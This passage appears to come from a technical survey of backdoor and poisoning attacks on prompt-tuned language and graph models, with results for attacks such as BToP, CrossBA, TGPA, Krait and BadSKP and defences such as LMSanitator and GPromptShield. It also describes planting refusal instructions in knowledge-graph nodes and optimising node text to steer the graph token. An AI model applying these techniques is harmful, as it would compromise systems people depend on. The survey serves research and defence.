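| CR, sentence structure | 90.9 | 97.3 | 98.5 | 97.5 |
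| CoLA (is a sentence grammatical?), rare word | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| CoLA, fixed sentence | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| CoLA, sentence structure | 60.9 | 74.8 | 94.3 | 98.8 |

Prompt tuning left the backdoor working in every row. Full fine-tuning weakened it considerably on SST-2 but had little effect on CR, so retraining all the weights does not reliably remove the backdoor. The CoLA results for word and sentence triggers are hard to interpret because the attacker's label is "ungrammatical". A stray word makes a sentence ungrammatical, so a clean model might often give the same answer.

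The amount of clean data also matters. As Wei and colleagues trained a backdoored RoBERTa on more news articles, attack success fell steadily with full fine-tuning but stayed high with a frozen backbone and a trained prompt.

But a backdoor can stay in the weights and lose some of its effect. Zhao and colleagues also tested P-tuning v2, which trains vectors at every layer, as prefix tuning does. On SST-2 with RoBERTa-large, average attack success was 58.8%, compared with 90.4% for the original P-tuning. The researchers attribute the drop to the larger number of trained parameters. The extra vectors can change the computation in later layers enough to override some of the backdoor, but users can't rely on this.

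Zhao and colleagues also mention an attack triggered by a prompt written in words. The model reacts to the wording of an instruction, and the attack may not involve a soft prompt.

### Backdoors that work on any task

Someone who publishes a backbone usually doesn't know what people will use it for, so they can't tie a trigger to a particular label. A task-agnostic backdoor ties it to a preset output vector *v* instead. The attacker trains the backbone's weights θ to minimise

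λₑ × distance( f(text with trigger; θ), v ) + λᵤ × (a loss that keeps clean outputs normal),

where the two λ values set the balance. Whatever the text says, the trigger now produces roughly the same hidden state, and the user's own classifier turns that state into some label.

The attacker can't predict which label a trigger will produce, so they plant several triggers whose vectors point in very different directions and later query the finished system to see what each one does. *Exploring the Universal Vulnerability of Prompt-based Learning Paradigm* (2022) applied this idea to models that users tune with prompts written in words, on the theory that such tuning hardly changes the model, though the user still updates the backbone's weights.

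Wei and colleagues tested this attack, BToP, and two similar ones, NeuBA and POR, on frozen backbones. Poisoning a RoBERTa-base model took less than 25 minutes on one graphics card. They planted six triggers in each model and ran 72 combinations of attack, backbone and dataset. Attack success was above 99% in 39 of them, made up of 20 of the 24 with P-tuning and 19 of the 48 with P-tuning v2.

In the BToP experiments, an attack counts as successful if any of the six triggers causes any wrong answer. That is much easier than producing one chosen label with one trigger, so the success rates aren't comparable with those in *PPT*. Most of the backdoors changed clean accuracy by less than a percentage point, but with RoBERTa-large, BToP noticeably lowered P-tuning's clean accuracy on restaurant reviews, from 60.8% to 49.9%.

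### Searching a backbone for preset vectors

Searching for a backdoor's trigger is difficult with text, because words can't change by small steps. Wei and colleagues ran PICCOLO, a leading trigger-search tool, on 12 backdoored models, and it recovered none of the real triggers. Their own tool, LMSanitator, searches instead for the preset output vectors.

It does so with a soft prompt. The tool inserts seven trainable vectors at a random place in ordinary sentences and trains them with the backbone frozen. The training loss rewards three things:

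- an output far from the one the same sentence gives without the vectors;
- nearly identical outputs for different sentences;
- an output unlike any suspicious vector found earlier.

A real trigger does the first two, while ordinary words rarely do either. The tool discards a result if the inserted vectors contain values outside the range of real word embeddings, or if the outputs still vary from sentence to sentence. If any result remains after 30 attempts, the tool reports a backdoor. The user needs about 2,000 clean sentences but doesn't need to know anything about the attack.

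The tool classified 92.8% of 960 models correctly. It wrongly flagged 29 of the 480 clean models and missed 40 of the 480 backdoored ones. Of those 40, 27 were versions of RoBERTa-large, nearly a quarter of the backdoored models of that type. Larger models appear to be harder to search.

When backdoors are rare, even a low rate of false alarms can make most flags wrong. If one downloadable model in 100 had a backdoor, the tool would correctly flag about nine of every 1,000 models and wrongly flag about 60. A positive result is a reason to investigate or choose another backbone, but it doesn't prove that somebody tampered with the model.

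A longer search of up to 1,000 attempts can recover most of the preset vectors in a model. In 42 backdoored models with six vectors each, it found 239 of the 252 vectors. It also found 11 of the 12 in two backdoored models that the NeuBA researchers published on Hugging Face.

### Catching triggers while the model runs

A user who has found the preset vectors can keep using the backbone and watch its outputs for them. Freezing the weights helps because a triggered input still produces an output close to the preset vector after the user trains a prompt.

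The monitor compares only the signs of the numbers in an output with those of a known preset vector, and flags the input as containing a trigger if at least 80% match. Wei and colleagues calculate that 768 random signs would match that well with a probability of about 10⁻⁶⁶. Real outputs aren't random, so the true risk of a false alarm must be higher, but the monitor didn't flag any clean inputs in the four cases they examined closely.

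When the defense flags an input, it removes one word at a time, then longer runs of words, until the match disappears. The model then classifies the remaining text. The table shows some of the better and worse results.

| Attack and backbone | Dataset | Attack success without monitor | With monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| BToP, RoBERTa-large | RTE | 100 | 0 |
| BToP, RoBERTa-large | Enron spam | 76.3 | 26.7 |
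| POR, RoBERTa-base | BoolQ (yes/no questions) | 100 | 3.6 |
| POR, RoBERTa-large | Yelp-5 (restaurant reviews) | 86.7 | 23.6 |
| NeuBA, BERT-base | AG News (news topics) | 99.9 | 23.9 |
| NeuBA, BERT-base | Yelp-5 | 81.0 | 37.1 |

Attack success fell below 1% in 40 of the 72 combinations and stayed above 15% in five. These are best-case results, because Wei and colleagues gave the monitor any preset vectors that the search had missed.

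An attacker who knows about the tool can train the backdoor to produce more varied outputs. The researchers tried this with POR on RoBERTa-base, using a news article task. At one setting, attack success was 78% and the tool detected half of the models. At a slightly stronger setting, it detected only 3%, but attack success also fell to 41%. The first result still shows a serious weakness in a method the paper describes as robust to such attacks.

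Zhao and colleagues take another approach that doesn't depend on preset vectors. They train a second copy of the suspect model on the user's clean data with random labels, updating only a few parameters. Because random labels give it no consistent pattern to learn, this copy has low confidence on clean inputs, but a trigger still produces high confidence. The system rejects any input on which the copy's confidence exceeds about 0.7. For LLaMA-7B with prompt tuning on SST-2, this reduced attack success from 100% to zero for both word and sentence triggers and lowered clean accuracy by one or two points. For triggers based on sentence structure, attack success fell only from 95.1% to 50.2%.

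Both defences look for a backdoor in the backbone, so scanning a clean backbone would not detect a trojaned prompt that the user adds afterwards.

### The missing tests on current models

The largest backbones in these experiments are LLaMA-7B, Vicuna-7B and MPT-7B, all from 2023, and LMSanitator's tests cover only smaller models of the BERT generation. There appear to be no comparable tests of soft prompts on text tasks with open-weight models from 2025 and 2026. The survey *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (2025) still presents *PoisonPrompt* as the recent work on prompt tuning. *A Survey of Attacks on Large Language Models* (2025) describes it alongside newer attacks that hide backdoors in LoRA modules.

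Almost all the experiments also use classification or tagging tasks, while people mostly use current models to write longer text. A backdoor that changes a whole reply would have to affect many tokens in a row, and these results don't show how many vectors that would take.

Backdoors may still fit in soft prompts for larger models. Lester and colleagues found that larger models needed shorter prompts to learn a task, and the same may be true of learning a trigger. Detection may work less well at larger sizes, since RoBERTa-large, with roughly 355 million parameters, was already the hardest model for LMSanitator to search.

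## Prompts for a frozen graph encoder, and attacks on them

Developers can also adapt a frozen graph encoder with a prompt. They first pretrain the encoder on unlabeled graphs, for example by training it to match two slightly altered copies of the same graph. For each new task, they then train only a graph prompt and a task head, a small classifier that turns the encoder's output into a label. None of the systems below includes a language model.

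To classify a single paper in a citation network, many of these systems extract a small graph containing the paper and everything within two links of it. They run message passing on this graph, pool the node vectors into one, and classify that vector. This lets the same method classify both single nodes and whole graphs.

### Three places to put the prompt

GPF is the method from Fang and colleagues described earlier, which adds one trained vector *p* to every node's features:

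X* = (x₁ + p, …, x_N + p).

All in One adds new nodes instead. *Are You Using Reliable Graph Prompts?* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes its prompt as a small graph of trained nodes, called tokens, with the same number of features as ordinary nodes. The dot product of a token's features with those of another token or an ordinary node determines the link between the two, so training the features also changes the links.

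GraphPrompt, which is unrelated to GraphPrompter, leaves the encoder's input alone. It multiplies each node's output vector h_v, number by number, by a trained vector *p* before pooling:

s = Readout({ p ⊙ h_v for every node v }).

Its task head has no trainable parameters. It averages the vectors of the labelled examples in each class and assigns a new graph to the class whose average is most similar to the graph's vector.

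The three-paper graph from earlier shows the difference. A has features (3, 0), B has (0, 3) and C has (6, 0), with edges A–B and B–C. Suppose the encoder adds each node's features to its neighbours' features, and pooling sums the resulting vectors. Without a prompt, the node vectors are (3, 3), (9, 3) and (6, 3), and the pooled vector is (18, 9).

| Method | Trained prompt in this example | Pooled vector |
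|---|---|---|
| None | – | (18, 9) |
| GPF | Add (0, 1) to every node's features | (18, 16) |
| All in One | Add a token with features (1, 0), linked to A and C | (30, 9) |
| GraphPrompt | Multiply every output vector by (0.5, 2) | (9, 18) |

The token's dot products with A, B and C are 3, 0 and 6, so it links to A and C if the threshold is, say, 2. Those two papers were already two steps apart, and the token adds another path between them.

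### Can a prompt imitate a change to the graph?

Fang and colleagues prove that GPF can reproduce the effect of any prompting function, including one that rewrites features, changes edges or attaches separate subgraphs. They also argue that GPF is theoretically no weaker than fine-tuning the whole encoder.

The proof relies on a simple encoder. Lyu, Qian and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-Context Backdoor Attacks against Graph Prompt Learning*, restate it for one linear layer whose outputs are summed:

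H = (A + (1 + ε)I) X W.

A is the table of links, X the features, W the frozen weights and I the identity matrix, and ε sets how much a node's own features count. If the graph has N nodes and its degrees add up to D, adding *p* to every node changes the pooled vector by (D + N(1 + ε)) pW. Any edit that would change the sum by ΔW therefore has an equivalent prompt:

p = Δ / (D + N(1 + ε)).

In the example, W leaves vectors unchanged, ε is 0, D is 4 and N is 3, so the divisor is 7. Deleting the edge B–C would change the pooled vector from (18, 9) to (12, 6), a difference of (−6, −3). Adding (−6/7, −3/7) to every node also gives (12, 6), with the edge still in place.

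The individual node vectors still differ. Deleting the edge gives A the vector (3, 3), but the prompt gives it about (1.29, 2.14). Matching all three node vectors requires a separate prompt for each node: (−6, 3) for A, (6, −3) for B and (−6, 0) for C.

That difference may explain an apparent disagreement in later papers. *Subgraph-level Universal Prompt Tuning* (2024) claims that prompting any non-empty subset of the nodes is enough. This works for a pooled sum, since adding (−2, −1) to B alone also gives (12, 6). *Learning and Editing Universal Graph Prompt Tuning via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) argues that every node needs a prompt, and that otherwise at least one prompting function cannot be achieved. Its proof begins by matching each node's features separately, which is stricter than matching their sum.

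The formula for *p* also depends on the graph. On a graph containing only A and B, the vector that imitates deleting their edge is (−0.75, −0.75), which differs from the vector for the larger graph. GPF trains one vector for all the graphs in a task, so it generally can't make a different edit to each. The theorem doesn't show that training will find the right vector, or that one exists for an encoder with nonlinear steps between its layers.

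### Who controls what

Three attacks put a backdoor into this arrangement at different points. In CrossBA (Lyu, Qian and colleagues), the attacker publishes the encoder. In the trojan graph prompt attack, or TGPA (Lin and colleagues), the attacker publishes the prompt. In *Krait* (Song, Singh and Palanisamy, 2024), the attacker poisons the data used to tune the prompt.

| Attack | What the attacker controls | What stays out of reach | Trigger |
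|---|---|---|---|
| CrossBA | The encoder and all its pretraining | The user's data, prompt and task head | Three linked nodes |
| TGPA | The prompt and usually the task head | The encoder's weights and pretraining data | A small subgraph generated for each target, with seven nodes in the main tests |
| Krait | Some training nodes and part of the tuning process | The encoder and its pretraining data | One subgraph for all targets, with ten nodes in the main tests |

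In all three cases, the attacker must also attach the trigger to a graph that the finished system classifies. That might be feasible in a payment network, where anyone can open accounts and send money between them, but it is much harder in a curated database.

### CrossBA: a backdoor in the encoder

The attacker doesn't know which labels the user will choose, so CrossBA ties the trigger to a region of the encoder's output. During pretraining, it makes the encoder give every triggered graph a vector close to that of the trigger alone and different from that of the same graph without the trigger. The user's task head later assigns some class to that region, so triggered graphs tend to receive that class.

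Two other parts of the objective hide the backdoor. One keeps the outputs for clean graphs close to those of a separately trained clean encoder. The other makes the trigger nodes' features resemble those of the node they attach to. Task-agnostic backdoors in language backbones also use preset outputs, but CrossBA adjusts the trigger and the target vector together so that the target stays within the range of normal outputs.

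Lyu, Qian and colleagues tested two kinds of encoder on five datasets of papers, products and enzymes. Users tuned their prompts with GraphPrompt or one of two versions of All in One, on 100 or 200 labelled examples per class. The tests covered five differences between pretraining and use: distribution, classes, dataset, domain and type of task. The attack success rate was at least 87% in every test.

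The table shows results for the change of domain, where an encoder pretrained on Amazon photo products classifies papers. The figures are percentages. Success is the share of triggered inputs that received the class tied to the trigger's vector.

| Prompt and encoder | Papers | Accuracy, clean encoder | Accuracy, backdoored encoder | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All in One, graph attention network | CiteSeer | 74 | 76 | 100 |
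| All in One, graph attention network | Cora | 58 | 73 | 100 |
| All in One, graph transformer | Cora | 73 | 73 | 100 |
| GraphPrompt, graph attention network | CiteSeer | 72 | 76 | 100 |
| GraphPrompt, graph transformer | Cora | 71 | 72 | 99 |

The researchers report that the backdoor lowers accuracy by at most six points. But in one of their tests, the backdoored encoder scored 15 points higher than the clean one. There is no obvious reason a backdoor would improve accuracy, so differences between training runs may be large enough to hide a real loss of a few points.

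An adapted version of GCBA, an older attack, also reached 100% attack success on CiteSeer with All in One and a graph attention network. But clean accuracy fell from 74% to 24%, so the system may have given nearly every input the same label. CrossBA's high clean accuracy rules out that explanation for its results.

Lyu, Qian and colleagues argue that prompting makes the backdoor easier to transfer. A prompt makes the user's graphs look more like the pretraining graphs to the encoder, which helps the real task but may also help the trigger work. Their theorem shows that a suitable prompt lowers an upper bound on the backdoor's loss, but this doesn't guarantee that the loss itself falls. Changing the number of prompt tokens in All in One had little effect on attack success. The experiments clearly show that backdoors survive prompting, but the evidence that prompting strengthens them is much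 weaker.

The only defence they tested, PruneG, deletes edges between nodes with dissimilar features and then removes small disconnected pieces. CrossBA still succeeded over 70% of the time in every setting and over 90% after a change of domain, partly because the attacker had trained the trigger's features to resemble its neighbours'. The researchers did not test GNNGuard, which reduces the influence of suspicious neighbours, because it requires training the encoder.

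A developer who builds graph tokens on a downloaded encoder could inherit this kind of backdoor. CrossBA's tests don't show whether the backdoor would survive the projector and change a language model's answer, and the paper leaves text-attributed graphs for future work.

### TGPA: a bad prompt for a clean encoder

Lin and colleagues assume that a trustworthy organisation publishes the encoder and a malicious service provider supplies the prompt. The provider can use the encoder and knows everything about the user's task, including its data. Since the provider trains the prompt privately, it can poison as many training examples as it likes.

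Training only the task head on poisoned data produces a weak attack. When the researchers adapted three older graph attacks this way, success rates with GraphPrompt stayed below 32% on Cora and PubMed. The head has too few trainable parameters to recognise the trigger and still classify clean graphs well.

TGPA therefore trains the prompt to help the attack. It starts from a clean prompt and head that already do the task, then alternates between two steps. One step trains the prompt and head on a mixture of clean and triggered examples, and the other trains a small network that produces a trigger for each target node. The finished prompt makes the encoder's output for triggered nodes easier to separate from its other outputs.

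The main tests used a graph convolutional network as the encoder and 100 labelled nodes per class. They also included GPPT, which classifies a node by predicting whether it should link to each class's token.

| Dataset and prompt method | Accuracy, clean prompt | Accuracy, trojaned prompt | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cora, GraphPrompt | 73.7 | 73.2 | 91.3 |
| Cora, All in One | 66.2 | 63.7 | 71.7 |
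| Cora, GPPT | 74.4 | 74.4 | 81.9 |
| CiteSeer, GraphPrompt | 64.4 | 62.7 | 94.2 |
| CiteSeer, All in One | 62.0 | 61.0 | 75.0 |
| PubMed, GraphPrompt | 71.0 | 70.4 | 88.3 |
| PubMed, All in One | 67.6 | 64.7 | 100 |
| PubMed, GPPT | 78.1 | 78.1 | 70.8 |

GraphPrompt's prompt is only one vector, but it could still carry a backdoor, as soft prompts for text can. The attack also worked when the encoder was pretrained on a different dataset from the one used for the task. With an encoder pretrained on PubMed and tasks on Cora and CiteSeer, the success rate ranged from 81.9% to 97.1%.

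Users may retrain what they download, which can erase a backdoor. To prepare for this, the attacker searches for the small change to the prompt that would damage the backdoor most, then trains the backdoor to work despite that change. The table shows attack success with GraphPrompt after a user changes the task head using clean data.

| Dataset | Nothing changed | User fine-tunes the head | User trains a new head | User fine-tunes the head, attack not prepared for it |
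|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 91.3 | 76.3 | 81.0 | 41.0 |
| CiteSeer | 94.2 | 78.1 | 87.5 | 45.2 |
| PubMed | 88.3 | 74.6 | 81.0 | 37.6 |

Fine-tuning the head lowered attack success by 14 to 16 points in Lin and colleagues' figures, although they describe the loss as less than 5%. The attack still works, and the preparation clearly helps it. On Cora, attack success was still 89.7% after fine-tuning the prompt alone and 80.1% after fine-tuning both the prompt and the head. Replacing the head therefore doesn't make an untrusted prompt safe. The tests don't cover discarding the prompt and training a new one on clean data, which would remove the backdoor.

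The researchers tested one defence, pruning edges between dissimilar nodes when the system is in use. Attack success rose slightly, from 91.3% to 93.6% on Cora and from 88.3% to 91.4% on PubMed. Pruning also reduced accuracy more with the trojaned prompt than with a clean one. On PubMed, accuracy fell from 70.4% to 62.4% with the trojaned prompt but rose from 71.0% to 71.4% with the clean one. An unusual loss of accuracy after pruning might help reveal a trojaned prompt, but two datasets are too few to establish that.

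### Krait: poisoning a few nodes during tuning

Krait exploits the similarity between a graph prompt and a graph trigger. All in One attaches a small subgraph to help the encoder with a task, while a backdoor attacker attaches one to cause an error. Krait makes its trigger by prompt tuning, then adds it to a few training nodes with changed labels.

The main version of the attack assumes considerable access. The attacker can alter the user's graph, read the encoder's output vectors, influence how the system generates prompts and supply a custom loss function. Song, Singh and Palanisamy suggest that a malicious service provider, or a user of a platform that allows custom training, might have this access. The attacker can't change the encoder or see its pretraining data.

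The attacker chooses training nodes near the boundary between classes, especially nodes whose neighbours mostly share one other label. An extra term in the loss moves triggered nodes towards the average vector of the target class and away from that of their original class. This term seems to matter more than the choice of nodes. When the attacker wanted all products in an Amazon computer catalogue to receive one label, the success rate was 74.4% with randomly chosen nodes, 73.6% with selected nodes, and 100% with selected nodes and the extra term.

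The experiments tested attacks on All in One with a graph transformer as the encoder. They covered three transfers between datasets: CiteSeer to Cora, a co-authorship network of physicists to CiteSeer, and the same network to the computer catalogue. The table gives the range of attack success over these transfers. The columns differ in when the attacker makes the trigger.

| Attacker's goal | In a separate run beforehand | During tuning, before the normal prompt | During tuning, after the normal prompt |
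|---|---|---|---|
| Turn one class into another | 99.5–100 | 31.1–62.2 | 38.1–59.6 |
| Turn every class into one target | 100 | 99.8–100 | 99.6–100 |
| Turn each class into the next | 6.7–25.3 | 17.3–31.8 | 16.1–31.9 |

Krait poisoned 2% of the training nodes in the classes it attacked, or between 0.15% and 2% of all training nodes. On Cora, two poisoned nodes were enough to make the model classify nodes from the smallest class as the largest class every time. Clean accuracy on Cora stayed between 85.8% and 86.8% for all the attacks. The last row shows that one trigger can't reliably send different classes to different labels.

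In another version of the attack, the attacker has no access to the custom loss or the intermediate vectors and makes the trigger with an open-source model. It poisoned 10% of the attacked nodes. In turning one Cora class into another, it succeeded every time when the attacker's model had the same type of encoder as the target, but only 41.3% of the time when it had a graph convolutional network and 26.7% when it had a graph attention network. The paper calls this setting black-box, but the attacker can still alter the user's training graph and knows some details of how the system prepares it.

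Song, Singh and Palanisamy tested three defences on the transfer from CiteSeer to Cora. One simplifies the table of links to remove unusual edges, and the other two add random noise to the node features or the encoder's outputs. Attacks that had succeeded every time still did so against the defences. Some weaker attacks became slightly more successful, and the success rate of one rose from 59.6% to between 60.9% and 64.0%.

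Checks for dissimilar neighbours may also miss the trigger. The researchers found that ordinary prompt tuning changes the similarity between neighbouring nodes in much the same way as poisoned tuning does. They expected GNNGuard to fail for this reason but didn't test it. Their suggestions include inspecting nodes that lie near a class boundary but receive very confident predictions. Confidence alone isn't useful, because most clean nodes also score near 1.

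Lin and colleagues object that Krait is designed mainly for prompts made of nodes and doesn't consider users who later fine-tune the prompt or head. The tests of the two attacks also used different datasets, numbers of labels and encoders. For these reasons, Krait's 100% and TGPA's 91.3% on Cora don't show that Krait is the stronger attack.

### How prompts fail on an attacked graph

An attacker who only wants to lower accuracy doesn't need a backdoor. *GPromptShield* (Song, Li and colleagues, 2026; first published as a 2025 conference paper) studies prompts that a user tunes on a graph with altered edges. The encoder was trained on clean data, and the attacks don't change node features.

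With only five labelled nodes per class, a few bad links can affect much of the tuning data. The prompt may learn to correct patterns the attacker created, then apply the same correction where those patterns are absent. GPF is especially vulnerable because it gives every node the same vector.

GPromptShield offers two remedies. The first tries to mend suspect nodes by giving them extra prompts. It looks for three kinds:

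- nodes with few links, whose neighbourhoods a single false edge can change most;
- nodes whose features differ from their neighbours' features;
- nodes at either end of an edge that a separately trained detector flags as unusual.

Each group has its own trained vector, and a node in several groups gets a weighted combination of those groups' vectors. For example, a paper with few links and dissimilar neighbours gets a combination of the first two vectors. Nodes in no group share a fourth vector. Training also makes the encoder's outputs for suspect nodes resemble those for other nodes, and removes links between nodes with dissimilar outputs.

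The second remedy adds labelled nodes without using the graph's links. It trains a small network on the labelled nodes' features alone and uses it to predict labels for other nodes. The system keeps the most confident predictions for each class and tunes the prompt on those as well. The developer can use this method with any kind of graph prompt.

The table gives accuracy on Cora with five labelled nodes per class. MetaAttack changed 25% of the edges and the other two attacks changed 50%. DICE removes links within classes and adds links between them. All methods used an encoder trained to reconstruct hidden features, except GraphPrompt, which needs its own kind of pretraining.

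| Method | Clean graph | MetaAttack | DICE | Random changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPF | 66.7 | 38.8 | 33.2 | 48.5 |
| All in One | 44.7 | 29.8 | 30.3 | 35.8 |
| GraphPrompt | 57.7 | 34.1 | 36.0 | 42.7 |
| GPromptShield, mending nodes | 62.5 | 62.5 | 52.6 | 48.0 |
| GPromptShield, ignoring links | 68.9 | 68.3 | 61.9 | 67.3 |

The system also classifies test nodes on the altered graph, so these scores combine two problems. The prompt may have learned the wrong correction, and the encoder may receive misleading neighbours even if the prompt is good. Tuning prompts on an attacked graph and then testing them on clean inputs would separate the two.

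The method that ignores links gave the best results here, but it also supplies extra training labels, which can help when there are only five per class. The results don't include the small feature-only network by itself, so they don't show how much the graph encoder adds. An attacker could also mislead that network by changing features or text, which none of the experiments tests.

The protection can lower accuracy on clean data. With the same encoder training on CiteSeer, ignoring links scored 59.7% on the clean graph, while GPF-plus, a version of GPF that gives nodes different vectors, scored 75.2%. Removing the mending method's prompt for dissimilar nodes lowered accuracy by up to 5.5 points, but removing its prompt for nodes with few links sometimes improved accuracy.

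### The "adaptive" attacks

Song, Li and colleagues also used a public collection of graphs that other researchers had altered to defeat particular defences. An adaptive attack targets the defence under test with full knowledge of how it works. The table shows accuracy on four sets of these graphs, with ten labelled nodes per class and the same encoder training as above. Cora-ML is a related citation graph of 2,810 papers.

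| Defence that the attack targeted | Cora-ML, GPF | Cora-ML, mending | Cora-ML, ignoring | CiteSeer, GPF | CiteSeer, mending | CiteSeer, ignoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN-SVD | 53.6 | 44.2 | 68.1 | 62.8 | 60.4 | 67.9 |
| GRAND | 37.0 | 43.9 | 65.9 | 34.2 | 60.3 | 66.2 |
| GNNGuard | 54.8 | 45.8 | 67.1 | 55.0 | 60.8 | 64.8 |
| GCN-Jaccard | 44.3 | 48.3 | 68.0 | 56.8 | 63.5 | 65.9 |

Ignoring links was the best of the three methods in every case. Mending nodes beat GPF in five cases and did worse in three, trailing by more than nine points in two of those three.

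None of these graphs came from an attack designed against GPromptShield, so the results measure how well it resists attacks aimed at other defences, a useful but easier test. An attacker who knew GPromptShield's rules could add links only between similar nodes, or choose changes that its edge detector misses. The experiments also don't include CrossBA, TGPA or Krait, so GPromptShield's effect on backdoors is unknown.

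### What the proof of a robust prompt requires

GPromptShield includes a theorem that a suitable prompt can make the encoder produce its clean output on an attacked graph. If the attack changes the table of links from A to Ã, the theorem claims that there is a prompt P with

f(Ã, X + P) = f(A, X).

The proof uses the same linear encoder as the theory of GPF. It factors P as NM, where the rows of M are the defence prompts and N determines how each node combines them. It then solves for M by inverting the matrix BN, where B = Ã + (1 + ε)I.

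B has one row and one column for each node, so BN can have an inverse only if there are as many defence prompts as nodes. The version of Cora used in the experiments would need 2,485 prompts, but the actual method uses at most four. Finding the solution also requires knowing which edges the attacker changed.

Even a separate prompt for every node can't always undo an attack. Suppose an attacker deletes the edge B–C from the three-paper graph, with ε still 0. A and B are now linked only to each other, so the encoder gives both the sum of their two feature vectors. Their outputs were (3, 3) and (9, 3) on the clean graph, but now they are identical, and they stay identical whatever prompts are added to the features.

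## Poisoned knowledge graphs that steer the soft prompt

A system that answers questions from a knowledge graph often copies text from the graph into its language model's prompt. An attacker who can edit the graph can hide an instruction in an entity's description, and the model may follow it instead of answering the question. In May 2026, Lyu and colleagues reported that this simple attack worked on three systems that use the graph only as text, but failed on G-Retriever and GNP, which also use a graph token. Their own attack, BadSKP, is designed to overcome this resistance by using text that also changes the graph token.

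### A test with ten questions

The researchers added an instruction meant to make the model refuse to the node for Cornell University, then asked five systems, all using Llama 2 7B, ten questions about the university. When asked which newspapers are associated with Cornell, the text-only systems (ToG, RoG and StructGPT) refused to answer, while G-Retriever and GNP named the newspapers. The paper prints only the replies to this question but describes the pattern as consistent.

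Ten questions about one entity can't show how general the difference is. The systems also differ in how they retrieve facts and word their prompts, so the graph token may not be the cause.

In *RAG Safety*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2025) ran a larger comparison with a different attack, which plants false facts instead of instructions. They attacked all 1,628 WebQSP test questions. The attacker could read the graph and add to it but had no access to the retriever or the language model. For each question, the attacker added up to 20 facts leading to five plausible wrong answers.

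| System | What the model receives | F1, clean graph | F1, false facts added | Relative drop | Attacker's answer ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoG | Text | 70.3 | 38.1 | 46% | 42.8% |
| SubgraphRAG | Text | 66.9 | 50.2 | 25% | 18.9% |
| G-Retriever | Text and a graph token | 52.4 | 46.3 | 12% | 15.0% |
| GCR | Text | 71.1 | 63.9 | 10% | 14.4% |

G-Retriever resisted poisoning better than two of the text-only systems, but GCR did about as well without a graph token. In GCR, one model proposes answers and a second, general-purpose model makes the final choice, which may filter out some false facts. G-Retriever may also have retrieved fewer false facts, but the researchers measured retrieval only for RoG and SubgraphRAG, which retrieved at least one false fact for over 90% of the questions. G-Retriever also started with a lower score, so it had less room to fall.

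Planted instructions don't always work on text-only systems either. *KEPo* (2026) reports that they do poorly against GraphRAG systems, which build their knowledge graph from documents, because they fail to change the graph's connections. Lyu and colleagues bypassed the graph-building step by writing their instruction directly into a node.

### The proposed cause: semantic anchoring

A token computed from the graph around Cornell should contain information about Cornell. Lyu and colleagues suggest that the token therefore moves the model's internal state towards the question and away from the planted instruction, an effect they call semantic anchoring.

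To measure it, they use the final hidden state **h**, from which the model computes the next token. They compare **h** with the hidden states of the question's tokens, Q, and those of the planted instruction's tokens, C. The anchoring margin is

Δ(**h**) = S_Q(**h**) − S_C(**h**).

Here S_Q is the average cosine similarity between **h** and the *k* states in Q most similar to it, and S_C is the same average for the states in C. If S_Q is 0.6 and S_C is 0.2, the margin is 0.4. If they are 0.4 and 0.5, the margin is −0.1, and the model's state is more similar to the instruction than to the question. The hypothesis is that an informative graph token raises the margin.

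The main evidence is an experiment on G-Retriever that varies the text and the soft prompt separately. The table shows the replies to the question about newspapers.

| Soft prompt | Clean text | Text with planted instruction |
|---|---|---|
| None | Says there are no newspapers | Refuses |
| Random vector | Says there are no newspapers | Refuses |
| Zero vector | Says there are no newspapers | Refuses |
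| Token from the clean graph | Names the newspapers | Names the newspapers |
| Token from the graph with the instruction | Not reported | Names the newspapers |

The researchers describe this as a two-by-four design, with two versions of the text and four soft prompts. The published results also include a condition with no soft prompt but omit one of the eight combinations.

They also compared hidden states for ten questions, with and without the graph token. The final state was more similar to the question's tokens when the graph token was present (p = 0.004). This test covers only S_Q, half of the margin. For the other half, they plotted similarities token by token and found that the final state moved closer to the instruction's tokens with a zero or random vector.

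These measurements don't establish why the model ignored the instruction. A model about to answer a question may well be in a state similar to the question's tokens, whatever led it to answer.

### The missing control

The clean-text column of the table shows a problem with the controls. Even with no attack, the model answered wrongly when the token was absent, zero or random, so removing the token was enough to break the system, at least for this question.

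The audit by Di Francesco and colleagues found the same thing without an attack. A zero token ruined G-Retriever's answers, while the average token hardly changed them. Shrinking the real token to the length of a word embedding lowered the WebQSP score to 4.85, so a random vector could fail simply because it has the wrong length.

The anchoring experiment has no control like the average token. G-Retriever's tokens are nearly identical for every graph, so a constant prompt with no graph input might protect the model just as well.

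In one of the anchoring results, tokens from the clean and altered graphs led to the same reply and nearly identical similarity patterns. The researchers see this as a sign that the anchor is stable, but a token that hardly depends on the graph would give the same result.

The missing experiment would keep the planted instruction in the text and replace the real token with each of the following:

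- the average token from the training graphs;
- a token computed from the graph of an unrelated entity;
- a constant vector trained through the same projector, in a system with no graph encoder.

If the model still answered the question in all three cases, ordinary soft prompting would be enough to explain the protection. If it followed the instruction in these cases but not with the real token, the graph's content would matter. The experiment would need several entities and many more questions. It would also need a score on clean text for each condition so readers could tell a successful attack from a broken system.

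Nobody appears to have run this experiment. Di Francesco and colleagues didn't test attacks, so the idea that a constant prompt protects the model is still a prediction.

### How BadSKP moves the graph token

In BadSKP, the attacker changes the text of a trigger entity and links up to 15 new nodes to it. Each new node starts as a copy of the entity's text, followed by an instruction and up to 50 tokens chosen by an optimisation procedure. The attacker's goal is to make the system either refuse questions about the entity or give irrelevant answers.

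A node's text can influence the graph token only through the text encoder, the graph encoder, the average over nodes and the projector. The average dilutes each node's effect. In a typical WebQSP subgraph of 18 nodes, one node supplies one of the 18 vectors. An attacker who controls that node and adds 15 more supplies 16 of 33, or almost half. In the researchers' tests, the success rate kept rising up to 20 added nodes, the most they tried.

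Searching directly for words that produce the desired reply works poorly because of this dilution. BadSKP starts by choosing a target hidden state for the model, **h**_adv, and works backwards from it. For refusals, the target is the average of the model's hidden states when it refuses other prompts. For irrelevant answers, it is the negative of the model's normal state for the question, so the optimisation moves the model away from its usual answer.

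The attack then treats a node's text vector as a list of adjustable numbers and minimises

L_bd = −cos(**h**, **h**_adv).

The gradients pass through the frozen backbone, the projector and the graph encoder, much as they do in ordinary soft prompt training. The attacker uses them to find an ideal vector for the node, but can only write text. In the last step, the attacker therefore looks for words whose text-encoder vector is close to the ideal one, using a second language model to keep the wording fluent.

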